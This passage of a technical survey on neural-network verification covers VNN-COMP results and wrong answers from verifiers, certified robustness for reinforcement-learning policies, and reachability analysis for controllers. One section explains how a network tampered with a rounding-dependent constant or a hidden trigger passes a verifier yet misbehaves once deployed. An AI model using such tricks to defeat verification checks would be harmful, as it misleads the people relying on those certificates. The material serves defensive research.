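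Bound propagation is slower than a Lipschitz certificate but can prove more kinds of property. Lipschitz and random-noise certificates show that a classifier's answer stays the same within some distance of one input. The ACAS Xu proofs show that a network never gives particular advisories across whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. These proofs need bounds on the outputs over a large region, and a single margin and a Lipschitz constant are usually too crude to provide them.

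## Competitions and audits: can the verifiers be trusted?

The algorithms described so far are sound in theory, but the verifiers that implement them are large programs, and bugs or rounding errors can make them issue false certificates. The best public evidence of how often verifiers give wrong answers comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which research teams run their tools on the same problems.

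### How the competition works

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the competition's rules. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, all in standard file formats. A tool can report that the property holds, report a violation with a counterexample, or give up. The organisers run every tool themselves on Amazon's cloud, where each team picks one of three equally priced machines. Related questions form a benchmark, and their time limits can total at most six hours.

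A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets zero for giving up. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75 percent likely to be right. The best tool on each benchmark then receives a score of 100 and the others a proportional score, so a benchmark with 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080.

For most questions, nobody knows the true answer. The organisers can check a "violated" answer by running the network on the tool's counterexample. They do not check a "holds" answer, and they count it as correct, even if it is false, unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

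VNN-COMP tests networks on their own, while ARCH-COMP, a contest that Sasaki and colleagues describe as complementary, tests them inside control systems.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, solving 2,575 of the 2,699 questions (95.4 percent). NeuralSAT, which borrows techniques from logic solvers, came second with 1,430.2 points, and PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, came third with 1,228.4.

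These three tools each solved at least 98 percent of the questions on seven of the regular benchmarks, including the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The table shows the percentage each tool solved on the other nine.

| Benchmark (2025) | Questions | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 85.0% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
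| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 194 | 100% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| cersyve (safety of controllers) | 12 | 100% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logic formulas) | 100 | 100% | 100% | 59.0% |
| MalBeWare (malware detection) | 150 | 100% | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 1,080 | 100% | 99.1% | 90.6% |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 50 | 100% | 60.0% | – |

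In the extended track, α,β-CROWN solved every question on four benchmarks. On the other five it left between 4.4 and 37.5 percent unsolved, with the largest share on small vision transformers.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results presented on 24 July 2026. The competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points, and solved every question in the extended track.

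A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions (93.8 percent) and Vibecheck 3,108 (92.1 percent). On 17 of the 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved at least 95 percent. The table gives the other seven, along with SoundnessBench.

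| Benchmark (2026) | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| CORA | 180 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Object detection (YOLO) | 72 | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 98.3% | 88.3% |

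Excluding the traffic signs, 191 of the 209 questions that α,β-CROWN did not solve concern the robustness of image classifiers. These networks have thousands of inputs and many unstable neurons, so case splitting is slowest on them.

### What the shares measure

The share a verifier solves depends heavily on how the questions are chosen. To increase difficulty, the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can certify. The "Challenging certified training" benchmark has ten questions for each of six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Its proposer deliberately chose three of each ten from those that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 36.7 percent of the benchmark's 60 questions unsolved. It had timed out on only 5.0 percent of the full set of 60,000 questions about the same networks.

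Many competition questions do not need an advanced verifier. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then bounds the network with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting any neurons. It solved 1,551 questions, or 46 percent, including 99.3 percent of those on malware detection.

α,β-CROWN's rise from 64.5 to 80.0 percent on CIFAR-100 in a year probably reflects some real progress. But the competition is not designed to measure progress between years, and its organisers list benchmarks for that purpose among their ideas for the future.

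The participants also influence the choice of benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and otherwise goes into the extended track, which has a separate ranking. This favours problems that many tools can already handle. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve any questions on traffic signs or on the stability of a drone controller, and both benchmarks were in the extended track. Participants propose benchmarks too, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 25 that year. Several organisers enter their own tools.

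The result files and scoring scripts are public, so anyone can recompute the ranking. It shows which tool, as configured by its own team, solved more of these questions than any other within these time limits, but not that the winner's proofs are correct.

### Wrong answers

Two benchmarks test correctness directly because the right answers are known. SAT ReLU encodes 50 logic formulas with a solution and 50 without, using networks much like those in the proof that verification is NP-hard. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that attacks such as PGD have trouble finding. Every property in its 2025 version was false, so a verifier was wrong whenever it reported that a property held.

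NeuralSAT gave 12 such answers and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, gave 18. Both tools still earned points for these answers in the official 2025 ranking.

The cause was rounding. The organisers discovered that the same counterexample could produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, so it might violate the property on the machine where it was found but not on the one where it was checked. The official ranking accepted a counterexample as proof of an error only if it violated the property on the checking machine with no tolerance. The organisers also published a second count that allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The table shows how "holds" answers that counted as correct in the official ranking became wrong in the second count.

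| Tool and benchmark (2025) | "Holds" accepted, no tolerance | Answers penalised, no tolerance | "Holds" accepted, with tolerance | Answers penalised, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, SoundnessBench | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT, SoundnessBench | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| NNV, CIFAR-100 | 190 | 0 | 171 | 19 |
| PyRAT, MetaRoom | 97 | 0 | 95 | 2 |
| SobolBox, safeNLP | 795 | 21 | 413 | 403 |

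NNV, from Vanderbilt University, scored highest on CIFAR-100 without the tolerance and zero with it. Its entry included a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either count.

The tolerance has a drawback, because it can count a correct proof as an error. A network whose margin never falls below 0.0000005 is robust, but an input that reaches this margin would count as a counterexample. The two added errors for PyRAT may therefore be correct proofs. This doubt does not arise on SoundnessBench, where the true answers are known.

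SobolBox is an extreme case because it reports that a property "holds" without proving it. It samples the input region, searches for the worst outputs and gives this answer if it finds no violation. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still came second on a power-grid benchmark in 2025. It earned credit there for 54 "holds" answers that no other tool refuted, because the scoring rules give a correct guess the same credit as a proof.

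The organisers tightened the checks for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the stated limits exactly, and a fixed version of the software recomputes the output. If that output violates the property exactly, the counterexample refutes any "holds" answer from other tools. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that answered "holds" lose none. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the software that recomputes the output also rounds.

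The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools in the regular track that year. Agate had 955 penalties, and its developer found a late bug that had corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. α,β-CROWN received its penalty on SoundnessBench, which its own team had designed.

These totals mix false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate how often the tools were unsound. The penalties also affect the ranking. On safeNLP, 86 penalties reduced NeuralSAT's score to zero, although it had solved 89.2 percent of the questions. Without those penalties, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

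The totals omit false proofs that nobody refuted. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, came tenth overall, solving 24.5 percent of CIFAR-100 and 3.3 percent of CORA. On the vision transformers, it answered "holds" to all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT's method may suit these networks unusually well, or its answers may be unsound. The results don't show which, because the benchmark excluded images on which a strong attack had succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT received the full 100 points for this benchmark, which accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN lost across the regular track.

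### A correct proof about the wrong program

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves properties of a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after each operation, so its output can depend on the precision and the order of additions.

Attackers can exploit rounding in the verifier or in the deployed network. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver that a verifier relied on. Jia and Rinard (2021) exploited rounding differences between the verifier and the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that their method works only if the two use different precision, and presents an attack that works without this condition.

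The two-input network shows how. Suppose somebody adds a constant to it,

d = 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

and changes the margin from m to m − 3(1 − d). In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the margin is unchanged and never falls below 0.5 on the square. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, a computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. If it adds from left to right, it gets d = 0. The margin becomes m − 3, which is at most −0.5, and the deployed network misclassifies every input in the square.

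Outward rounding, the standard safeguard, keeps the exact value inside the verifier's interval. But suppose the verifier adds in a different order and computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. Every step is exact, so outward rounding changes nothing and the verifier gets the interval [1, 1]. It certifies the network, and its proof is correct for the real-number network.

*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that more advanced variants of interval arithmetic have the same problem. The paper also tests verifiers on networks with hidden triggers that respond to the precision or order of operations in the deployment environment rather than to any particular input. Every verifier tested failed to bound the deployed networks correctly.

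Such an attack requires someone who can tamper with the network and knows how it will run. If nobody has tampered with the network, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so a margin of 0.5 should be safe, but a margin of a millionth may not be. But Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025) showed that, even without a trigger, changing only the order of operations can create adversarial inputs.

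Outward rounding covers the deployed program if the verifier uses the same order of operations and the same precision. But on parallel hardware, the order can vary from run to run. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a neuron may add thousands, so a verifier cannot check each order separately.

A cruder allowance can cover all of them. A classical result limits the error of a sum, computed in any order, to roughly the number of additions times the relative rounding error times the sum of the absolute values. For d this allows an error of about 4, so the verifier could not rule out d = 0 and would rightly refuse the certificate. But such allowances accumulate over the layers and may be too loose for large networks. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. Both approaches still depend on the hardware and software following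 the assumed rules.

### Proofs that another program can check

Bugs in the verifier itself call for a different remedy. A verifier can write out its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. The branch-and-bound proof for the two-input network, for example, has three cases. For each case, the file would list the straight lines that bound the neurons and the resulting bound on the margin. The checker has to confirm only three things:

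- The cases cover every combination of neuron states.
- Each line really does bound its ReLU on the stated interval.
- The bound on the margin follows and is positive.

Finding the proof may require a long search on a graphics processor, with clever rules for choosing splits, but checking it requires none of this. The checker can also use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A bug in the search can then waste time or produce a proof that the checker rejects, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

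Researchers, including NeuralSAT's developers, are already working on verifiers that produce such proofs. The VNN-COMP organisers have a longer-term goal of requiring a proof for every "holds" answer. Tools already have to supply counterexamples, so this rule would hold both kinds of answer to the same standard. It would also settle cases such as ACT's 200 transformer answers. But the proofs could be very large, because β-CROWN can need hundreds of thousands of branches for one question.

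The checker may have bugs too. TorchLean addresses this with an interval checker in Lean, whose small core program verifies every step of a proof. If the check succeeds, the bounds hold for the network as described in Lean, whatever program produced them.

Users must still trust Lean's core, the statement of the property, and the translation of the trained network into Lean. The interval check assumes exact arithmetic, so it would also accept the two-input network with the added constant. Ruling out the failure in deployment requires a separate proof that the program's rounding cannot change the sign of the margin.

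## Policies that act on perturbed observations

A certificate for an image classifier covers a single decision, but a robot or a game-playing program makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects what it observes next. Reinforcement learning trains neural networks for such tasks by trial and error. At each step, the network receives an observation of the system's state and picks an action. The action moves the system to a new state and earns a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going well. The function from observations to actions is the policy, and one run of the task is an episode. Training adjusts the network to raise the total reward over an episode.

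In CartPole, a standard test, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The policy can push the cart left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical, up to 200 steps.

Many policies rely on a Q-network. For each action, it estimates the total future reward if the policy takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. This estimate is the action's Q-value, and the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. The total usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (often 0.99) for each step of delay.

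### Attacks on game-playing policies

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They produced the policies with DQN, which trains a Q-network, and with TRPO and A3C, which train the action probabilities directly. Each policy received the last four frames as grey images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1.

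The fast gradient sign method needs a correct class, but a game frame has no correct action, so Huang and colleagues treated the policy's highest-ranked action as correct and changed the frame to make that action less likely. For DQN, they first had to convert the Q-values into probabilities, because picking the largest value has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

In many cases, a radius of 0.001 at least halved the policy's score. This is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so an attacked frame saved as an ordinary image file would be identical to the original. An attacker would therefore need access to the numbers after the program has rescaled the screen, which makes the result limited evidence about attacks through a camera.

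Concentrating the same total change on a few pixels did even more damage. At a radius of 0.001, that total is enough to turn about 28 values from black to white. In Pong, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one.

The attacks also transferred. Perturbations computed on one policy lowered the scores of others trained for the same game, though usually by less when the training algorithm differed. DQN policies tended to be the most vulnerable. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) independently found at about the same time that very small perturbations easily fool such policies.

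The one-step attack that Huang and colleagues used does not target the mistakes that would reduce later reward the most, so an attacker who plans ahead could do more harm.

### What changes from classification

The perturbation changes only the observation the policy receives. If an attacker shifts the observed position of a pedestrian by 20 centimetres, the pedestrian does not move, and the robot's next state depends on the true position. The robot's observation determines the true state only to within a box around the observed values.

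Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out further differences between classification and control. A verifier for classifiers can just flag a decision as sensitive, but a robot still has to act. There is also no label for the correct action. Some actions are slightly worse than the best one and others are disastrous, whereas a classifier's wrong answers usually all count the same. A wrong action also changes later inputs, so one mistake can lead the policy into states it never saw in training.

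A single perturbation radius makes sense for pixels, but usually not for the inputs to a policy, which come in different units such as metres, radians and metres per second. Certificates for policies therefore often use a separate radius ε_i for each input, which may be zero if the attacker cannot change that input.

### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, which uses bound propagation to choose actions without changing the trained Q-network. At each step, CARRL uses Fast-Lin to compute a lower bound on each action's Q-value over the box around the observation, then picks the action with the highest lower bound.

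Suppose a robot's Q-network gives "straight on" a value of 8 and "turn left" a value of 5 at the observed position. Over the box, the value of "straight on" ranges from 1 to 10 and that of "turn left" from 4 to 6. The ordinary policy goes straight on because 8 is higher than 5, but CARRL turns left because it compares the lowest values, and 4 is higher than 1.

Everett and colleagues added a certificate that bounds how much value can be lost by choosing the cautious action. In this example, the best action for the true state has a Q-value of at most 10, the highest upper bound, and the chosen action has a Q-value of at least 4, so the loss is at most 6. This guarantee is weak, and it gets weaker as the box grows or the bounds loosen.

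The first experiments simulated a vehicle moving among pedestrians. It travelled at one metre per second, chose among 11 changes of heading, and received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. The attacker changed only the observed position of the other agent, by up to 0.23 metres. CARRL reduced collisions, and for radii up to about 0.1 it also increased the reward under attack. At larger radii the reward fell because the vehicle drove away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

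On CartPole, the two papers report these average scores for separately trained networks with two layers of four neurons. The perturbations affected all four inputs.

| Study | Perturbation | Score without it | Score with it | With CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lütjens and colleagues | Random noise up to 0.25 | 199 | 141 | 180 (radius 0.05) |
| Everett and colleagues | Attack of 0.075 | 200 | 105 | 200 (radius 0.1) |

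An attack of 0.075 radians changes the observed angle by about 4 degrees, and the pole has a margin of only 12 degrees. Everett and colleagues also tested the method on Pong, with an attacker who moved the ball down by up to seven pixels. The policy could compute its exact worst case by trying every possible position of the ball. On all three tasks, the defence worked best when its radius was close to the size of the attack.

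Computing the bounds is fast enough for real-time use. A CartPole decision took 0.68 milliseconds with them and 0.24 without. In the pedestrian task, tighter bounds from a full linear program led to the same action as these bounds in more than 99 percent of steps for radii below 0.1.

The scores of 180 and 200 are experimental results and do not come from the certificate. The attacks targeted the ordinary Q-network and ignored CARRL's rule for choosing actions. Experience with obfuscated gradients suggests that an attack adapted to CARRL might have lowered the scores further.

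The certificate bounds the network's Q-values, which may differ from the reward the system will earn. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has produced the correct Q-values, but they suspect that this assumption fails at large radii, where the box contains states far from the training data. Even correct Q-values would not guarantee the reward, because they are calculated for optimal actions from the next step onwards, and the attacker can prevent those actions by continuing to perturb the observations.

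### Training policies to react less

Other researchers changed how they trained policies. In 2020 Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an attacker to the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. In a standard Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The adversarial version adds a set B(s) of allowed observations for each state s. The attacker picks any observation from B(s), the policy acts on it, and the system moves on from the true state s.

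Zhang and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss. For a policy that outputs action probabilities, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, write it as

average over visited states s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π(s), π(ŝ) ) ]

Here π(s) is the policy's distribution over actions in state s, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The penalty is small if no allowed observation changes the policy's behaviour much. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as finding the worst adversarial example, so Zhang and colleagues either bounded it with a convex relaxation or searched for it with noisy gradient steps.

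The model also gives a bound on the harm from an attack. Let F be the average, over the states that the policy visits, of the largest shift in action probabilities that an allowed observation can cause. If no single reward exceeds R in size, the attack can reduce the expected total by at most

2·(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·R·F

The square arises because errors build up in two ways. With a discount factor γ, about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so the policy has about that many chances to take a wrong action, and each wrong action can affect about that many later rewards.

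For γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800·R·F. The discounted total lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200R. The bound is therefore informative only if F is below about 0.01, meaning the worst observation shifts the action probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

Pedley and colleagues prove that setting some of a network's weights to zero can never worsen a related bound, which limits the shift by a product of layer norms. On three simulated robots that hop, walk or run, they report that this pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25 percent while the policies kept at least 95 percent of their normal performance. Their title overstates the theorem, because a policy with a better bound is not always more robust. For example, if two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the output is their difference, the output is 0 whatever the attacker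 does to x. Removing one connection lowers the product of norms, but the output then changes with x.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) introduces RADIAL, which trains policies on a loss built from interval bounds, much as Gowal and colleagues did for classifiers. Suppose the best action's Q-value lies in [4, 6] over the box and another action's lies in [3, 5]. The intervals overlap, so a perturbation might change which action the policy chooses. If training moves the second interval down to [1, 3], no perturbation in the box can change the choice.

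### From single steps to a whole episode

If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, proofs about single steps can be combined into a proof about a whole episode. Suppose the episode starts in a known state s₀, and a verifier proves that the policy picks the same action for every observation in the box around s₀. An attacker limited to that box can't change the action, so the system moves to the same next state s₁ as it would without an attack. If the verifier can prove the same at s₁ and at each later state in the episode, no attack within the radius can change the trajectory or the total reward.

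The argument fails if even one step is unproved. If the action at step 50 might change, the system might reach a different state at step 51, and all the later proofs concern states it may never visit. A CartPole episode needs up to 200 successful proofs. If each proof succeeded independently with 99 percent probability, all 200 would succeed in only about 13 percent of episodes.

A verifier can continue past an unproved step by following every action that the attacker might cause. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), the 2022 framework CROP obtains some of its lower bounds on total reward this way. With two possible actions, k unproved steps can lead to 2^k trajectories. In a random environment, the verifier would also have to cover every state that chance might produce. Proofs that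 include the system's dynamics can treat sets of states together.

A complete chain of proofs shows only that the attack doesn't change what the policy does. If the policy would have dropped the pole without the attack, it still drops it. Each certificate in the chain covers one decision, as the ACAS Xu proofs do, and connecting the certificates requires a simulation or a model of the system.

### Bounds on the total reward

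Policy smoothing bounds the total reward directly, without proving that any particular action stays the same. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation at every step, as randomized smoothing does for a single image. The attacker has one budget τ for the whole episode. If δ_t is the perturbation at step t, then

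√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ τ

Suppose that without an attack the noisy policy earns at least C with probability p. Under any attack within the budget, it still earns at least C with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the smoothing theorem for classifiers with "earns at least C" in place of the winning class, but the proof is harder. The noise at one step affects later states, and the attacker can decide how to spend the remaining budget as the episode unfolds. Kumar and colleagues proved that in the worst case the attacker spends everything on the first step, which reduces the problem to a single perturbation.

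Combining the formula for several values of C gives a lower bound on the expected reward. Suppose that a noisy CartPole policy scores at least 100 in 99 percent of episodes and 200 in 90 percent. If τ = σ, the two probabilities remain at least 90.8 and 61.1 percent under attack. The expected score is therefore at least 100 × 0.908 + 100 × 0.611, or about 152. The same calculation gives 189 without an attack and about 86 with τ = 2σ.

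As with images, the network can be any size and the guarantee is statistical. The method also works for random environments, since it only requires playing many episodes. However, the bound covers the noisy policy's average score, not its score in any one episode.

The budget is also small compared with those of box attacks. The attack by Everett and colleagues moves four inputs by 0.075 each at every step, so over 200 steps the total Euclidean length is 0.075 × √800, or about 2.1. On a game screen of 84 × 84 pixels, changing every pixel by one grey level in a single frame requires a budget of 84 grey levels.

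In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) tried to train policies that get better bounds. Earlier researchers had only trained on noisy observations, but CAMP also widens the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, which makes it harder for a perturbation to change the chosen action. Adding this goal to ordinary Q-learning inflated the Q-values and disrupted training, so they used two networks. A reference network learns the Q-values in the usual way, while the main network imitates its choices and widens the gap.

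They certified each policy by playing 10,000 noisy episodes. CAMP gained most on a version of CartPole in which the policy sees the last five states, where it doubled the certified score for budgets between 0.2 and 1 at σ = 0.4. It also clearly outperformed training on noise alone in a simulated motorway task. The gains on Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist were smaller. In Pong they were clearest for budgets between about 11 and 64 grey levels, less than the 84 needed to change every pixel in a frame by one level. Training took about twice as long on most tasks, and the method works only for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions.

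When Wang and colleagues attacked the policies with PGD and a version of AutoAttack's search, the policies scored above the certified bounds. The gap may be partly because the attacks started using their budget at the first step and did not search for the most damaging moments.

The same experiments show why per-step proofs rarely cover a whole episode. For each policy, Wang and colleagues recorded the smallest gap between the Q-values of the two best actions in 10,000 CartPole episodes. It was zero after training on noise alone and at most 0.0002 with CAMP, on a task where Q-values can reach about 87. At some step, then, the two values were almost equal, and a tiny perturbation could change the policy's choice. A bound on total reward can allow for such changes, because switching between two about equally good actions may barely reduce the reward.

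### Bounds for risk-averse goals

An average can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify a measure that also penalises variation between episodes:

(1/β) · ln( average of exp(β · total reward) ), with β < 0

For small β, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. If β = −0.5, a policy that always earns 1 scores 1. A policy that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability has the same mean but scores 0.76.

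Li and colleagues get a lower bound by replacing the set of possible attacks with a larger one, which contains all distributions of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked distribution. Finding the worst distribution in this set is a convex problem whose dual has only two unknowns, and they estimate the averages in the dual by running episodes. The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that an early perturbation influences everything after it, but a later one might still do more damage. Kumar and colleagues' result supports the assumption for attack budgets measured by Euclidean length, but other measures need a separate argument.

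The experiments used CartPole, a spacecraft-landing task called Lunar Lander, and a machine-maintenance problem. Even when the certified quantity was the plain average, risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially for large budgets. On Lunar Lander, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and budgets up to 1, the bounds improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8.

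The maintenance problem suggests a reason. A machine's wear ranges from 0 to 10, and a repair costs 2 below level 9 and 5 from level 9 up. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes some threshold. A risk-averse policy has a lower threshold, so it still repairs a badly worn machine if an attacker makes the machine look somewhat less worn. If the threshold is too low, the policy makes unnecessary repairs, and the certified bound falls again. CARRL's vehicle had a similar problem when its radius was too large and it drove away from pedestrians instead of towards its goal.

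## Controllers in closed loop: bounding where the system can go

A verifier with a model of how the system moves can propagate a whole set of possible states forward in time instead of following each trajectory separately. This bounds the system's state, such as a car's position and speed, as well as the network's output.

### Reachable sets

Suppose that the policy π observes the state x_t, and that the model f gives the next state:

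x_(t+1) = f(x_t, π(x_t))

The one-step reachable set of a set X contains every state that this closed loop can reach from X in one step:

R(X) = { f(x, π(x)) : x in X }

Repeating the calculation from a set of initial states X₀ gives the reachable set at each time step: R₀ = X₀, R₁ = R(R₀), R₂ = R(R₁) and so on. A typical specification is that no R_t touches an unsafe region and that the final set lies inside a goal region.

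Computing the exact sets of states the system can reach is intractable for most networks, so verifiers compute larger sets that contain them. As with any relaxation, a property proved for the larger sets also holds for the true ones, but if the proof fails, the property may or may not hold.

The model can include an attacker who perturbs observations. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) allows a bounded error in every observation and a bounded disturbance in every movement. The reachable sets then cover every sequence of perturbations within these bounds, including those that change the policy's action.

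### How errors grow from step to step

Consider a cart whose state x is its distance from a target, with negative values on the left. A small network chooses the push u:

next x = x + 0.5u
u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For every x this network outputs −x, so the next state is 0.5x. If x starts in [−1, 1], the true reachable sets are [−0.5, 0.5], then [−0.25, 0.25], and so on.

A verifier that bounds the network first and then the dynamics finds that x and u both lie in [−1, 1]. It treats them as independent, so it bounds the next state by [−1.5, 1.5]. That interval allows for x = 1 together with u = 1, which would push the state away from the target, but the network never outputs u = 1 when x = 1. The second step starts from the larger interval and multiplies the width by 1.5 again.

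Linear relaxation keeps u as a function of x. If x lies in [−r, r], each ReLU lies below the line (z + r)/2 and above αz, where α is between 0 and 1. The upper bound on the next state uses the lower line for ReLU(x) and the upper line for ReLU(−x):

next x ≤ x − 0.5αx + 0.25(r − x) = (0.75 − 0.5α)·x + 0.25r

The right-hand side is largest at x = r, where it equals (1 − 0.5α)·r. By symmetry, the lower bound is −(1 − 0.5α)·r, so each step multiplies the width by 1 − 0.5α.

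| Method | Factor per step | Radius after 5 steps | Radius after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and u independent | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 |
| Relaxation, α = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relaxation, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.056 |
| Relaxation, α = 1 (exact) | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

In a single pass, the bounds from the best and worst slopes differ in width by a factor of two, which a classifier with a large margin can often tolerate. After ten steps, they differ by a factor of 1,024. Suppose the cart has to get within 0.1 of the target. It does so in four steps, and the bound with α = 1 proves this. With α = 0.5 the proof needs nine steps, and with α = 0 it never succeeds.

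Optimising the slope for the final bound, as α-CROWN does, leads to α = 1, the best slope here. The standard rules for choosing slopes do not lead to it. All slopes enclose the same area on a symmetric interval, so CROWN's area rule does not determine one, and Wong and Kolter's parallel line gives α = 0.5.

Now suppose an attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.1. The exact radius then changes from r to 0.5r + 0.05 at each step and falls towards 0.1. The attacker can therefore keep the cart about 0.1 from the target, but cannot make it keep drifting away.

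With more than one state variable, the shape of the set causes another error, called the wrapping effect. If the system rotates a box of states, the new box needed to enclose it is larger, even when every other calculation is exact, as in Morawiecki and colleagues' example of the rotated square.

### Carrying CROWN into the loop

Everett and colleagues' method, ReachLP, computes each reachable set in three stages. First, CROWN bounds the policy above and below by linear functions of the observation. ReachLP then substitutes these functions into the equations of motion, choosing the upper or lower one according to the sign of the policy output's effect on the next state. Finally, it maximises and minimises each coordinate of the next state over the current set. Each of these optimisations is a linear program in general, but a short formula solves it if the current set is a box.

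They tested it on a point mass with two state variables, position and velocity, over five steps. The policy had two layers of five neurons. The error in the table is the excess area of the computed set, relative to the smallest box around simulated states.

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, with network and dynamics separate | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| ReachLP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| ReachLP, initial set cut into 16 pieces | 0.263 s | 34 |
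| Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set cut into 16 pieces | 670.26 s | 12 |

Keeping the link between state and control reduced the error by a factor of about 400 and took no extra time. Reach-SDP, an earlier method based on a slower kind of convex optimisation, gives tighter bounds than ReachLP on the whole set. When the set is split into 16 pieces, ReachLP gives tighter bounds than Reach-SDP in a small fraction of the time. An error of 34 is less serious than it sounds, because the controller steers towards a point and the true set becomes very small.

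Dividing the initial set gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. Splitting each coordinate into four pieces makes 16 cells in two dimensions and almost 17 million in twelve. Everett and colleagues bounded two seconds of a six-dimensional quadrotor's motion in 0.11 seconds without dividing the initial set.

ReachLP was designed for linear dynamics, with an extension to polynomial dynamics. For general nonlinear models, Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the policy and the dynamics together over a box, and repeat this at each step.

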